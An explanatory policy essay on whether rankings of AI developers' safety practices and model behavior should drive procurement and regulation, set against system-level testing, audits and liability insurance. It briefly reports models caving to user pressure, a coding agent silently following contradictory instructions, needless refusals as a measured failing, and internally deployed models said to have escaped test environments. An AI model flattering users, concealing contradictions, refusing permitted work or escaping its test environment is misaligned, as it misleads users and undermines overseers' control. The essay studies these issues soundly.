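# Using rankings of AI developers' behavior in procurement and regulation

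## What the rankings measure and how they could be used

Several organizations now score AI developers, the companies that train AI models and sell or release them. Some grade what a company does and discloses, such as whether it has published a safety policy or lets outsiders test its models before release. Others test the models and count how often they deceive, flatter or follow malicious instructions. Anyone can use either kind of score to rank the companies.

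A procurement officer could use a ranking of AI developers' behavior to choose among competing bids, and a legislator could use it to decide which companies should face stricter rules. How much either should rely on it depends on what went into the scores and on what happens to a company that scores badly.

A *practice index* is a grade for what a company does and discloses. A *behavioral score* is a number that summarizes how a model acts on a set of tests. A *developer ranking* orders companies by either of these. Each company has one practice index, so it can be used to rank companies directly. Behavioral scores describe individual models, so anyone using them to rank companies must first average the scores of each company's models.

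### Practice indices

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a prominent practice index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies. Institute staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Most of the evidence came from public documents and press reports. Five of the nine companies also answered the institute's 35-question survey.

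Seven outside reviewers, most of them academics who work on AI or its governance, then gave letter grades, which convert to numbers from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get a company's overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

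The table shows the results alongside those of the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025).

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (1st) | 2.66 (1st) | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (2nd) | 2.28 (2nd) | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (3rd) | 2.01 (3rd) | C |
| Meta | 1.10 (6th) | 1.32 (4th) | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (5th) | 0.88 (5th) | D- |
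| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (8th) | 0.87 (6th) | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 (4th) | 0.65 (7th) | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (7th) | 0.47 (8th) | F |
| Mistral | not included | 0.33 (9th) | F |

The top three stayed in the same order, and their scores barely changed. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, which lowered its grade from C+ to C on the scorecard, although the grade is still C+ in the results text of the same report.

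The lower ranks changed more. Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but in December only 0.07 points had separated fourth place from sixth. Meta was the only company whose score rose. Alibaba climbed two places even though its score fell.

Some of this movement reflects events. Reviewers marked xAI down because people had used its Grok model to generate sexual images of children on a large scale, and they credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework. Some of it may reflect changes in the index. The institute added an indicator on safety incidents and another on military use, and the panel lost two members and gained one. Answering the survey is also an indicator. Of the two companies, only xAI answered in December and only Meta in July.

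An overall score also combines matters that a buyer may not care about equally. Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems more capable than people. No company got higher than a D+ in that domain. One of the ten indicators under information sharing is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. That may indicate the company's attitude to risk, but it's hard to see how it would help a hospital choose software to summarize patient records. The trade publication eWeek, in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), judged the index more useful for assessing a vendor's governance than for ranking products.

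The choice of indicators is also open to dispute. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes developers who release their model weights, the files that let customers run and modify a model themselves. The objection has some merit, since one indicator measures whether users can remove a model's safeguards, and a company that publishes its weights will find it hard to score well on that. But open weights can't fully explain Mistral's rank. DeepSeek and Z.ai also publish the weights of their best models, and both beat Mistral on the safety tests the reviewers consulted. Mistral had also published no safety framework, which it could have done while still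 releasing its weights.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers only frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they will identify and contain catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework that fully met every criterion would score 100%. Anthropic's scored 34%, OpenAI's 33% and Cohere's, the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18% across the twelve.

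Scores this low could reflect an unreasonable standard, so the researchers checked what is feasible now by combining the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that matched all of these would score 54%, three times the median. Most developers could therefore improve a great deal by copying commitments that a competitor has already made. Even this combined score is 46 percentage points short of full marks, because the benchmark's standard is higher than anything the industry has written down.

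In this assessment Meta (21%) comes out just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), the reverse of their order in both editions of the AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues say the order differs because they scored only what each framework commits a company to, and Google's relied more on phrases that leave the company free to decide later. They acknowledge that taking commitments at face value is a weakness, since companies may not keep them. For example, xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report them. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that finished third.

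### Behavioral scores

To make a behavioral score, a tester writes scenarios, runs every model through them, has a judge grade the responses, and averages the grades. The judge is usually another AI model, because people would take too long to read thousands of transcripts. Academics and government bodies, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, make these scores.

*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) is a recent example. Parikh wrote nine short scenes in which a user pushes a model to abandon a position it should keep. In one, the user insists with growing contempt that 5 × 9 is 54. In another, the user wants a doctor's note for a sick day they didn't take. Sixty models from 13 companies went through each scene twice, receiving the same four messages regardless of their replies. Six AI judges then labeled each conversation by whether the model held its position or gave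 in. Parikh independently labeled 198 conversations, and the judges' agreement with those labels was between 0.84 and 0.91, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Averaging by company gives a ranking. On the first three scenes, Anthropic's models gave in 8% of the time, Google's 25%, OpenAI's 30% and Meta's 38%. On the six scenes that Parikh wrote later, the rates were 7%, 44%, 38% and 58%, in the same order. Anthropic ranks first and Meta last of these four both times, but Google and OpenAI swap places.

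Scoring the scenes also requires a judgment about what good behavior is. Most of the difference between companies in the later set comes from one scene, where a nursing student wants to drop out in the last semester to run an online shop and asks the model to be happy for them. OpenAI's 2026 models warn the student twice and then apologize for doing so. Parikh counts the apology as giving in, but grants that a reasonable person might also apologize. A buyer who thinks the apology was kind would want a different score.

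The AI Safety Index also contains behavioral scores. Four of the nine indicators in its current-harms domain are collections of safety tests that others had run on one leading model per company. Their results can differ considerably from the overall grade. On HELM Safety, a Stanford suite that covers harmful requests and social bias, Alibaba's model came top with 0.98 out of 1, though Alibaba ranks sixth in the index. xAI's model had the third-best average on the tests collected by the Center for AI Safety, which include lying under pressure, yet xAI ranks seventh. Meta's model had no results on any of the four. These discrepancies aren't errors, since a company can sell a model that does well on tests while having no published safety framework and a bad record of incidents.

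Customers use a *deployed configuration*, which is a model version together with its system prompt (the standing instructions that a business gives it), filters, settings and tools. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gave coding agents instructions that contradicted the documentation of the project they were working on. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash followed the instructions without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies when it ran inside Google's own coding tool, and in all six when it ran inside another tool, OpenCode. Six replies per tool is a small sample, but the difference is a reason to be wary of treating a model's score as a score for every product built on it.

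### What a company average leaves out

Averaging the scores of a company's models hides the differences between them, which matters more when the models differ widely. The invented example below shows two companies with three models each. Each number is the percentage of test conversations in which a model gives in to pressure, so lower is better.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
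| **Similar models:** Company A | 8 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| **Similar models:** Company B | 28 | 30 | 32 | 30 |
| **Scattered models:** Company A | 2 | 5 | 23 | 10 |
| **Scattered models:** Company B | 10 | 25 | 55 | 30 |

Both halves of the table have the same company averages and therefore the same ranking. When each company's models behave similarly, a buyer can choose well by company name alone, because any model from A gives in less often than any model from B. When the models are scattered, a buyer who picks A for its good average may end up with its third model, which gives in more than twice as often as B's first.

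*Between-developer variance* is how much the companies' average scores differ from each other. *Within-developer variance* is how much scores differ among one company's models. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of all variation in scores that lies between developers. The closer it is to 1, the more accurately a model's score can be predicted from its developer alone. The standard estimate, which corrects for differences between averages that arise by chance, is 0.98 for the similar models and 0.22 for the scattered ones.

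*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) tested 18 models from six developers and found substantial variation among models from the same company, even though the companies' averages kept the same rank order. A ranking based on one leading model per company gives no information about this variation.

### Four uses of a ranking

The mildest use of a ranking is to inform readers, who decide for themselves whether to act on it. The Future of Life Institute states a similar aim for its index, which is meant to make companies' practices visible and comparable and so put pressure on their reputations. A misleading score does limited harm in this use, because readers can look at the evidence behind it and discount it.

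A buyer can also make the score one factor in comparing bids. Suppose a tender gives five of its 100 points to the AI Safety Index, in proportion to a company's score out of 4.3. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in July 2026 would be worth less than half a point, and its lead over last-placed Mistral about 2.7 points. A modest difference in price or quality would outweigh either lead.

Under a condition of eligibility, by contrast, a small difference in score can determine whether a company may bid. A government that required an overall score of at least 1.0 would have admitted seven of the eight companies in the December 2025 edition, including DeepSeek at 1.02 but not Alibaba at 0.98. Seven months later, the same rule would have admitted four of nine. A department that had signed a contract with xAI in the spring would have had an ineligible supplier by summer.

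The most consequential use of rankings is to trigger legal duties, for example through a law that orders extra audits for any developer below a certain grade. This is called *regulatory reliance*, which means that a law or official rule attaches consequences to a rating that someone else produced. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for violating its own published safety framework, so the penalty depends on the company's conduct rather than an outside grade. Under a law that did rely on grades, a company with an undeserved bad score could not escape the duty by switching to less demanding customers, since the duty would apply to everything it sold in that jurisdiction. An undeserved good score would be a problem for everyone else, because it would excuse a company from precautions that the legislature thought necessary.

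## The case for rating developers

### What the makers of the ratings want

The people who publish practice indices have more modest aims than getting regulators to rely on them. The stated aims of the Future of Life Institute's first index, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, were to foster transparency, promote better safety practices and help the public tell real safety measures from empty claims. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who sat on the review panel, hoped it would also lead companies to copy their more responsible competitors. Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI, said that group's ratings would "fill a hole" until governments did their own assessments (Chow, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, 2024).

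Stelling and colleagues list the readers SaferAI has in mind. Regulators could check whether safety frameworks meet legal requirements, investors could judge their exposure to AI risks, and businesses that build on a developer's models could see what liabilities they might inherit. In each of these uses, a person reads the evidence and then decides, and none involves a minimum grade for bidders or a law tied to rank. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, wants a different kind of binding law. He told Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, that he would like an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines, with companies having to convince experts that a model is safe before selling it.

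The case for attaching contracts or legal duties to a company's rating therefore draws mostly on arguments from purchasing, law and economics.

### Buying from one company for years

A hospital that builds an AI model into its records system is usually choosing a supplier as well as a model. Its programmers write software around the developer's interface, and its staff learn how the product behaves. During a three-year contract, the hospital could run several models that didn't exist when it signed. Nobody can test those models in advance, so the hospital has to guess what they will be like from what the developer has done before.

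A company's average helps predict how its next model will behave, even when its models vary widely. In the half of the invented example above where they do, Company A's three models gave in to pressure 10% of the time on average and Company B's 30%. The standard way to predict each company's fourth model is to take the company's average and pull it toward the average of all the models, here 20%. If ρ is the intraclass correlation and k is the number of models tested per company, the company's own average gets a weight of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), and the overall average gets the rest. With ρ = 0.22 and k = 3, the weight is about 0.46, which gives predictions of 15.4% for A and 24.6% for B. In the half where each company's models are similar, the weight is 0.99, which gives predictions of about 10% and 30%. A buyer who knows only who will make the next model should prefer A in both cases, but the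 predicted gap is about 9 points when the models vary widely and about 20 when they are similar.

Changes in a developer's score may matter too. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's score for Google DeepMind rose from 1.76 to 2.01, while its score for xAI fell from 1.23 to 0.65. A customer signing a long contract could reasonably care about that difference. But trends over so few editions can easily reverse. DeepSeek's score, for example, rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47.

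Instead of forecasting, the hospital can test each new version before switching and negotiate the right to stay on the old one, in which case the company's average matters much less.

### Risks that no product test covers

A developer can cause harm in ways that have little to do with the products it sells. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give several examples. A developer could guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign adversary steals it. It could fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It could quietly abolish the internal body responsible for preventing both. Testing the company's products might not reveal any of these failures.

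Developers also use models that they haven't released. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that privately runs a powerful model to make money on financial markets. They also imagine a company with two models, a capable agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology and a much weaker model trained on dangerous biological data. Testing each model separately could miss the danger of using them together. Internal use is already causing trouble. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has pointed to recent incidents in which internally deployed models escaped their test environments.

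Such failures can also reach customers later. Developers use their models to help build new ones and to monitor their systems. If one of those models works against its developer's intentions, it could pass the fault on to products that customers buy.

An index of developers' practices can cover some of how a company makes decisions. In the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had disclosed when outside safety tests took place relative to its internal use of a model, and that OpenAI had completed those tests only after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers also noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, and that it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. A buyer worried about how a company makes decisions would learn more from these findings than from any behavioral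 score.

But raters who work from public documents can't learn much about a company's internal practices either. The institute concedes that it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored 16 companies on promises made from 2023 onward and gave credit only for what each company had published about itself. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. An auditor with access to a company could tell whether its zero reflected poor security or a sensible decision not to describe its defenses.

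### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main argument is about what a law should apply to. A law about models needs a rule for which models it covers, and they think any such rule will quickly go out of date. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a later amendment added a $100 million cost threshold). Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1 and the much smaller o1-mini, which got much of their ability from doing more computation while answering a question. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly have missed o1-mini, even though it beat many leading models at math and coding.

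Changing the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because legislators would still have to define which computation counts toward it. A training run may fail halfway and restart. One model may generate the data that trains another, and future models may keep learning after release. States could differ on whether to include the computation used in these cases, and developers would have a reason to keep their totals just under the threshold. Legislators would also have to decide how much a developer can modify a model before it becomes a new one.

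A law could apply to any model that shows a dangerous property, such as a strong tendency to deceive, instead of counting computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for such properties, at a time when the public depends on them to do so.

They are also skeptical of regulating how AI is used. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses whose AI systems materially affected people's access to services or jobs. They argue that, read literally, the bill might have covered a small firm that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. Such a law would also put the burden on AI developers' customers, who can rarely detect or fix a fault that arose in training.

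*Entity-based regulation* applies the law to the company rather than to individual models. One proposed wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research toward broadly capable AI. These developers might have to report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of their systems, so regulators wouldn't need to decide where one model ends and the next begins. Regulators already treat banks partly in this way, since a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. By contrast, drug regulators approve individual products, which makes sense because a pill stays the same after it leaves the factory.

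A developer might try to avoid the law by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating companies under common control as one. They are more concerned that dangerous capabilities could spread to developers too small for the law to cover. They admit they have no very good answer for those companies, but think the largest developers would still need rules of their own. The US government may be moving in this direction. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that would make binding rules for all frontier developers.

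I find no ranking in Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. They would cover every company whose spending, which accountants can measure, is above a threshold, however well the company behaves. Supporters of ratings could respond that two companies with equal budgets may deserve different amounts of scrutiny. But if behavioral scores determined the amount of scrutiny, a developer that found and disclosed a fault in its own model could bring more regulation on itself, which is the incentive Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid.

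### Paying for care that buyers can't see

Careful developers spend money on testing, security and staff who can delay a release. Customers who can't tell this care from good publicity won't pay extra for it. The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in his 1970 paper "The Market for Lemons", with used cars as the example. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, which makes the average car worse and lowers the price again.

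Suppose half of all AI developers are careful. A license is worth $100 to a customer if the developer is careful and $60 if it is careless. Supplying a license costs a careful developer $85 and a careless one $50. If customers could tell the two apart, the careful developer could earn up to $15 per license and the careless one up to $10, so being careful would be more profitable.

Customers who can't tell careful products from careless ones will offer at most the average value, $80. The careful developer would lose $5 on every license at that price, so it either leaves the market or stops being careful. Customers eventually realize that only careless products remain, and the price falls to $60. A customer who would have paid $90 for a careful product can no longer buy one.

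An accurate public rating would solve this problem, and a fairly accurate one would help. If a rater classified each kind of developer correctly 70% of the time, customers would pay up to $88 for a well-rated product (0.7 × $100 + 0.3 × $60), and a careful developer with a good rating would make $3. At 60% accuracy, customers would pay only $84, and the careful developer would lose money even with a good rating.

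Developers can't show that they are careful just by saying so, because careless ones can say the same. Bengio made much the same point when he endorsed SaferAI's ratings, saying in a statement reported by Chow that companies shouldn't grade their own homework.

The argument assumes that customers want the kind of care the rating measures. A hospital would probably pay more for a model that doesn't deceive its doctors. It has less reason to pay for protection against the theft of model weights, since most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. For risks like that, a perfectly informed customer might still choose the cheaper product, and only a legal requirement would change the outcome. Ratings are also just one of several remedies for hidden quality. Akerlof discussed guarantees, brand names and licensing, and a large AI customer can often insist on a warranty or run its own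 tests.

### Whether ratings have changed what companies do

Ratings might improve conduct even if no customer or law used them, because companies dislike ranking low. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. They also warn that a company may make strong promises just to look good. Evidence from individual cases is suggestive at best, and some of the claims come from the raters themselves.

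In his interview with Kulp, Tegmark gave the example of Google becoming more open about its whistleblowing policy. The index may well have helped, since its survey contains 16 questions on the subject. But in July 2026 the institute still listed only Anthropic and OpenAI as having published such a policy. Google DeepMind and Meta had either shared details through the survey or published related material. More disclosure also doesn't mean employees can safely speak up, and the reviewers cited complaints of retaliation at DeepMind.

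Ratings may also encourage companies to participate in the survey. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of its December edition, Cumming (2025) called the participation of five companies a win for transparency. The total was still five in July 2026, as Meta had joined but xAI had left. The reviewers also linked Meta's changed attitude toward AI risk to a leadership reshuffle.

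The most informative comparison may be between xAI and Mistral. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, both promised to publish a safety framework. That October, SaferAI gave xAI zero out of five and also put Mistral in its lowest category, "very weak". Campos said he hoped xAI would publish something within six months. xAI published a draft framework, then a final version in August 2025, while Mistral still had none in July 2026. The rating may have prompted xAI to publish, but so may its earlier promise, and neither was enough to get Mistral to publish one. xAI's final version also dropped the specific capability thresholds in the draft. Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

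Overall scores show no steady improvement either. For the seven companies that appear in all three of the latest editions of the AI Safety Index, the average score rose from 1.40 in July 2025 to 1.64 in December, then fell to 1.47 in July 2026. The comparison is rough because the indicators and the panel changed. Some improvements may also have come from legislation, since several companies updated their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

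The highest-rated companies have retreated on one of their most important promises. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The panel called this "moving the goalposts", Axios reported. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* makes a similar complaint about the three leading developers and concludes that the country needs enforceable federal rules. Anthropic had replaced its promise to pause on its own with one that depends on what competitors do, but its overall score barely changed.

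## The case for testing systems or setting minimum requirements instead

Some critics of developer rankings would score each deployed configuration instead, because the same model can behave well in one product and badly in another. Others would replace rankings with minimum requirements for every developer, checks that companies meet them, and liability when they don't.

### Scoring the system a customer uses

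A business can change how a model behaves without retraining it. The model reads the system prompt before the user's message, so an instruction there to ask about allergies before recommending a drug can affect every answer. A business can also add a filter, a separate program that can block a request or reply regardless of what the model would have done. Tools make a model's errors more serious, because a model connected to a pharmacy's ordering system can order the wrong dose as well as recommend it.

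*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical clinical products built on one model. One product passes a question about drug interactions straight to the model and shows its first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before answering. The paper represents behavior as *f(M, S, C)*, where *M* is the model's weights, *S* is the *scaffold* (the prompts, memory, tools and interface around the model), and *C* is the context, such as who the users are and who supervises them. Both products have the same *M*, so a score that depends only on *M* must be the same for both.

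They tested how much the scaffold matters on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Each model answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four system prompts, which made 60 transcripts per model and 180 in all. Twelve of the questions left out information that a good answer would need. One prompt was that of a plain chatbot. The others told the model to ask clarifying questions first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer. Two raters, who didn't know which prompt had produced which transcript, scored how well each one helped the user verify the answer, from 0 to 2. These are the averages for the twelve incomplete questions:

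| Model | Plain | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Support verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The verification prompt raised Claude's score to the maximum on all twelve questions but did not change GPT-4o's average. Llama did best with the plain prompt. A buyer would rank Llama first of the three if they planned to use the plain prompt, but Claude first if they planned to use the verification prompt.

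Each average comes from only twelve transcripts, the differences for Llama could be chance (p = 0.063), and GPT-4o dates from 2024. More fundamentally, the verification prompt asked for exactly the behavior that the raters scored. Models evidently differ in how they respond to such a request, which a buyer would want to know. But the experiment is weaker evidence that a prompt would change a tendency the prompt doesn't mention, such as deceiving users.

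Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran a much larger test, scoring 60,112 answers from six models to questions about bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals. Each model answered directly and inside three scaffolds. Two of these, one that alternates reasoning with actions and one that uses several cooperating agents, lowered the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which split each question into parts for separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. However, it also tended to lose the multiple-choice options, and changing a question's format can move a score by 5 to 20 points even without a scaffold. Some of the drop may therefore come from the changed format rather than from a change in the model's behavior.

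The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, against 15.1% for the choice of question set. That supports relying on general scores, but the averages hid large changes in opposite directions. On the flattery questions, the scaffold that splits up the user's request lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. A buyer who can't afford that might at least test scaffolds that rewrite or split up the request, since the other two barely changed the averages.

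Vishwarupe and colleagues want testers to publish an *alignment profile* instead of a single score. This short form records what kind of claim the tester is making, what the tests found, which scaffold and users the tests involved, and which configurations the results cover. "Not measured" is an acceptable entry and would be common. None of the 16 benchmarks the researchers examined scored whether a model helps users check its answers.

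*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an evaluator's findings should apply to a defined system and use, never to a developer, a model family or a brand. This is the conclusion most directly opposed to ranking companies. Under this approach, a favorable finding about a system that screens job applicants in one country wouldn't carry over to another country or to the next version of the model.

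### The cost of testing every system

Suppose a hospital pays $50,000 to test a system that summarizes patient records, and the developer replaces the underlying model three times a year. Repeating the test after each replacement would cost $150,000 a year. If a hundred hospitals did the same, they would spend $15 million a year, much of it on nearly identical tests.

Thorough investigations can cost far more. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used $400,000 worth of computation to investigate one hacking incident at the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI, whose systems were involved, paid for the computation. Few hospitals could afford to commission a similar investigation.

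Buyers also lack information that only the developer has. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside company for data about its own algorithm. When state auditors asked for that data, the agency couldn't provide it completely or on time.

Supporters of system-level testing have partial answers. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve independent evaluation for risky uses, so a company might need it for a hiring tool but not for drafting emails with the same model. Buyers with similar needs could share results. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that testers agree on a few standard scaffolds, which would make models comparable again. The published results would then resemble a ranking, but of models under stated conditions rather than of companies.

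None of this helps a buyer judge a model that doesn't exist yet, or notice that a developer is careless with its internal systems. The case for minimum requirements begins with these company-wide risks.

### Auditing the whole company

A minimum requirement can be a number that regulators check each model against, without needing to know which company did best. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a Chinese technical standard that requires a generative AI model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

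Other requirements, such as keeping model weights secure, are harder to check from outside. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts with access to confidential information verify developers' claims about safety and security. The lead author, Miles Brundage, used to head policy research at OpenAI and founded AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits.

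Like supporters of developer ratings, Brundage and colleagues want to assess the company as a whole. An auditor who examines only the best-known product could miss an internal tool with weaker safeguards, an error they call *portfolio blindness*. They also share the concern that a change in configuration, such as a new tool or a relaxed filter, can make a finding misleading within days or weeks, so they want findings to expire when the underlying conditions change. But their auditors would report whether particular claims are true rather than rank companies.

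The proposal has four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which describe how confident auditors can be in their findings. A high level doesn't mean that a company is safe, since auditors could be highly confident that its safeguards are very poor.

AAL-1, *limited assurance*, is an examination of one system that usually takes a few weeks. A small team tests several versions of the model through its programming interface, can switch off some of the filters, and reads a limited set of internal documents. The team can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and obvious gaps in the company's paperwork, but it mostly has to rely on what the company says and wouldn't notice a model the company hadn't disclosed. Brundage and colleagues put the cost at roughly $300,000 to $600,000. According to Fortune (2026), this level resembles the outside testing that developers already use.

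At AAL-2, *moderate assurance*, auditors spend months at the company. They interview staff in several departments, read records of decisions, and rerun a sample of the company's own tests. They also check that the model they examine is the one customers get. This should expose negligence and cherry-picked results, but auditors could still miss sophisticated fraud or a problem in an area they didn't sample. The estimated cost is $1 million or more.

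At AAL-3, *high assurance*, auditors monitor the company for several years. They can examine any system or decision, and they see major training runs and releases as they happen. Someone other than the company has to pay for the audits. Most attempts at concealment should fail, but a company could still fool an auditor by tampering with the monitoring equipment.

AAL-4, *very high assurance*, is for a company that may cheat whenever it can. Several independent teams would make surprise inspections, check records secured in the computing hardware, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying an arms-control treaty and suggest that it could support an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. They estimate that either of the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

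In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already feasible and AAL-2 would be by mid-year. The upper two levels might be ready in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They also wanted governments to require audits when buying AI, especially for health and defense.

Brundage and colleagues would audit companies against the law, industry best practice and the company's own policies. A company's own policies make a weak minimum because the company can pass more easily by promising less. For example, leading developers have weakened or dropped their pause commitments, so an audit against those commitments would now be easier to pass. An effective minimum therefore has to come from outside the company.

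### Licensed private regulators

In 2019, Hadfield and Clark (who works at Anthropic) first proposed a way to set and enforce such minimums. They think that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry bodies lack the democratic authority to decide questions such as what counts as discrimination. Under their proposal, called a *regulatory market*, the government decides what outcome it wants, licenses private regulators that can achieve it, and requires every developer to hire one.

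For biological weapons, the government might require high confidence that nobody can use a model to make certain toxins. An expert panel would license companies whose testing provided that confidence. The licensed companies would compete for developers' business on price and efficiency, which would give them a reason to invent better tests. A company that failed to meet the government's requirement could lose its license.

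American lawmakers have taken up parts of this idea under the name *independent verification organizations*. On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating them (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). The law doesn't require any developer to hire one. Connecticut has set up a pilot with up to five such organizations, and a company they verify can use the result as evidence in civil cases. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 but hasn't said who will approve the auditors. Several federal bills would also make verification compulsory.

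Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a private regulator might help its clients cheat to keep their business, and that there might be too few clients for real competition. Their main answer to cheating is that the government would measure results and revoke licenses. They also expect oversight to become easier, since a government could supervise five or ten regulators instead of, say, a thousand companies.

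That advantage mostly disappears for frontier AI. The latest AI Safety Index covers only nine companies, so supervising five regulators instead would save little effort. If three regulators shared the nine companies equally, each would lose a third of its clients if one developer left, so it would find it hard to be strict with any of them.

### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

Weil (2026), a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, bases his objection in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* on this conflict of interest. He expects developers who choose and pay their certifiers to look for lenient ones. In credit ratings, this arrangement is known as issuer-pays. He argues that threatening to revoke licenses doesn't solve the problem, because a government would need expertise to tell when a certifier was too generous, and it turned to certifiers because it lacked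 that expertise.

Having companies pay for their own certification can work when customers care about the result. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which certifies electrical products, began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers, who had to pay when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay UL, but their customers still want products that won't catch fire. With AI, much of the harm could fall on people who aren't customers.

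Weil would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum coverage and make sure insurers could pay. Insurers would lose money on claims if they underestimated a developer's risk and lose the client if they overestimated it. They could hire the same experts as a certifier, require safety improvements as a condition of coverage, and reassess a developer when it started a major training run or released its weights.

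The main difficulty is the lack of data on losses. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion, and the true chance of a claim for the full amount is 1% a year. Ignoring expenses, the insurer needs an annual premium of $10 million. A rival that thinks the chance is 0.5% offers the policy for $5 million and gets the business. The rival will lose $5 million a year on average, but it has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of going ten years without a claim and looking like the better judge of risk during that time.

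Weil replies that insurers covered satellites, nuclear reactors and cyberattacks before they had much data, and that they can charge more when a risk is unclear. Those cases show that insurers will sell such policies, but not that their first prices were accurate. Premiums would have to be accurate to replace an auditor's judgment.

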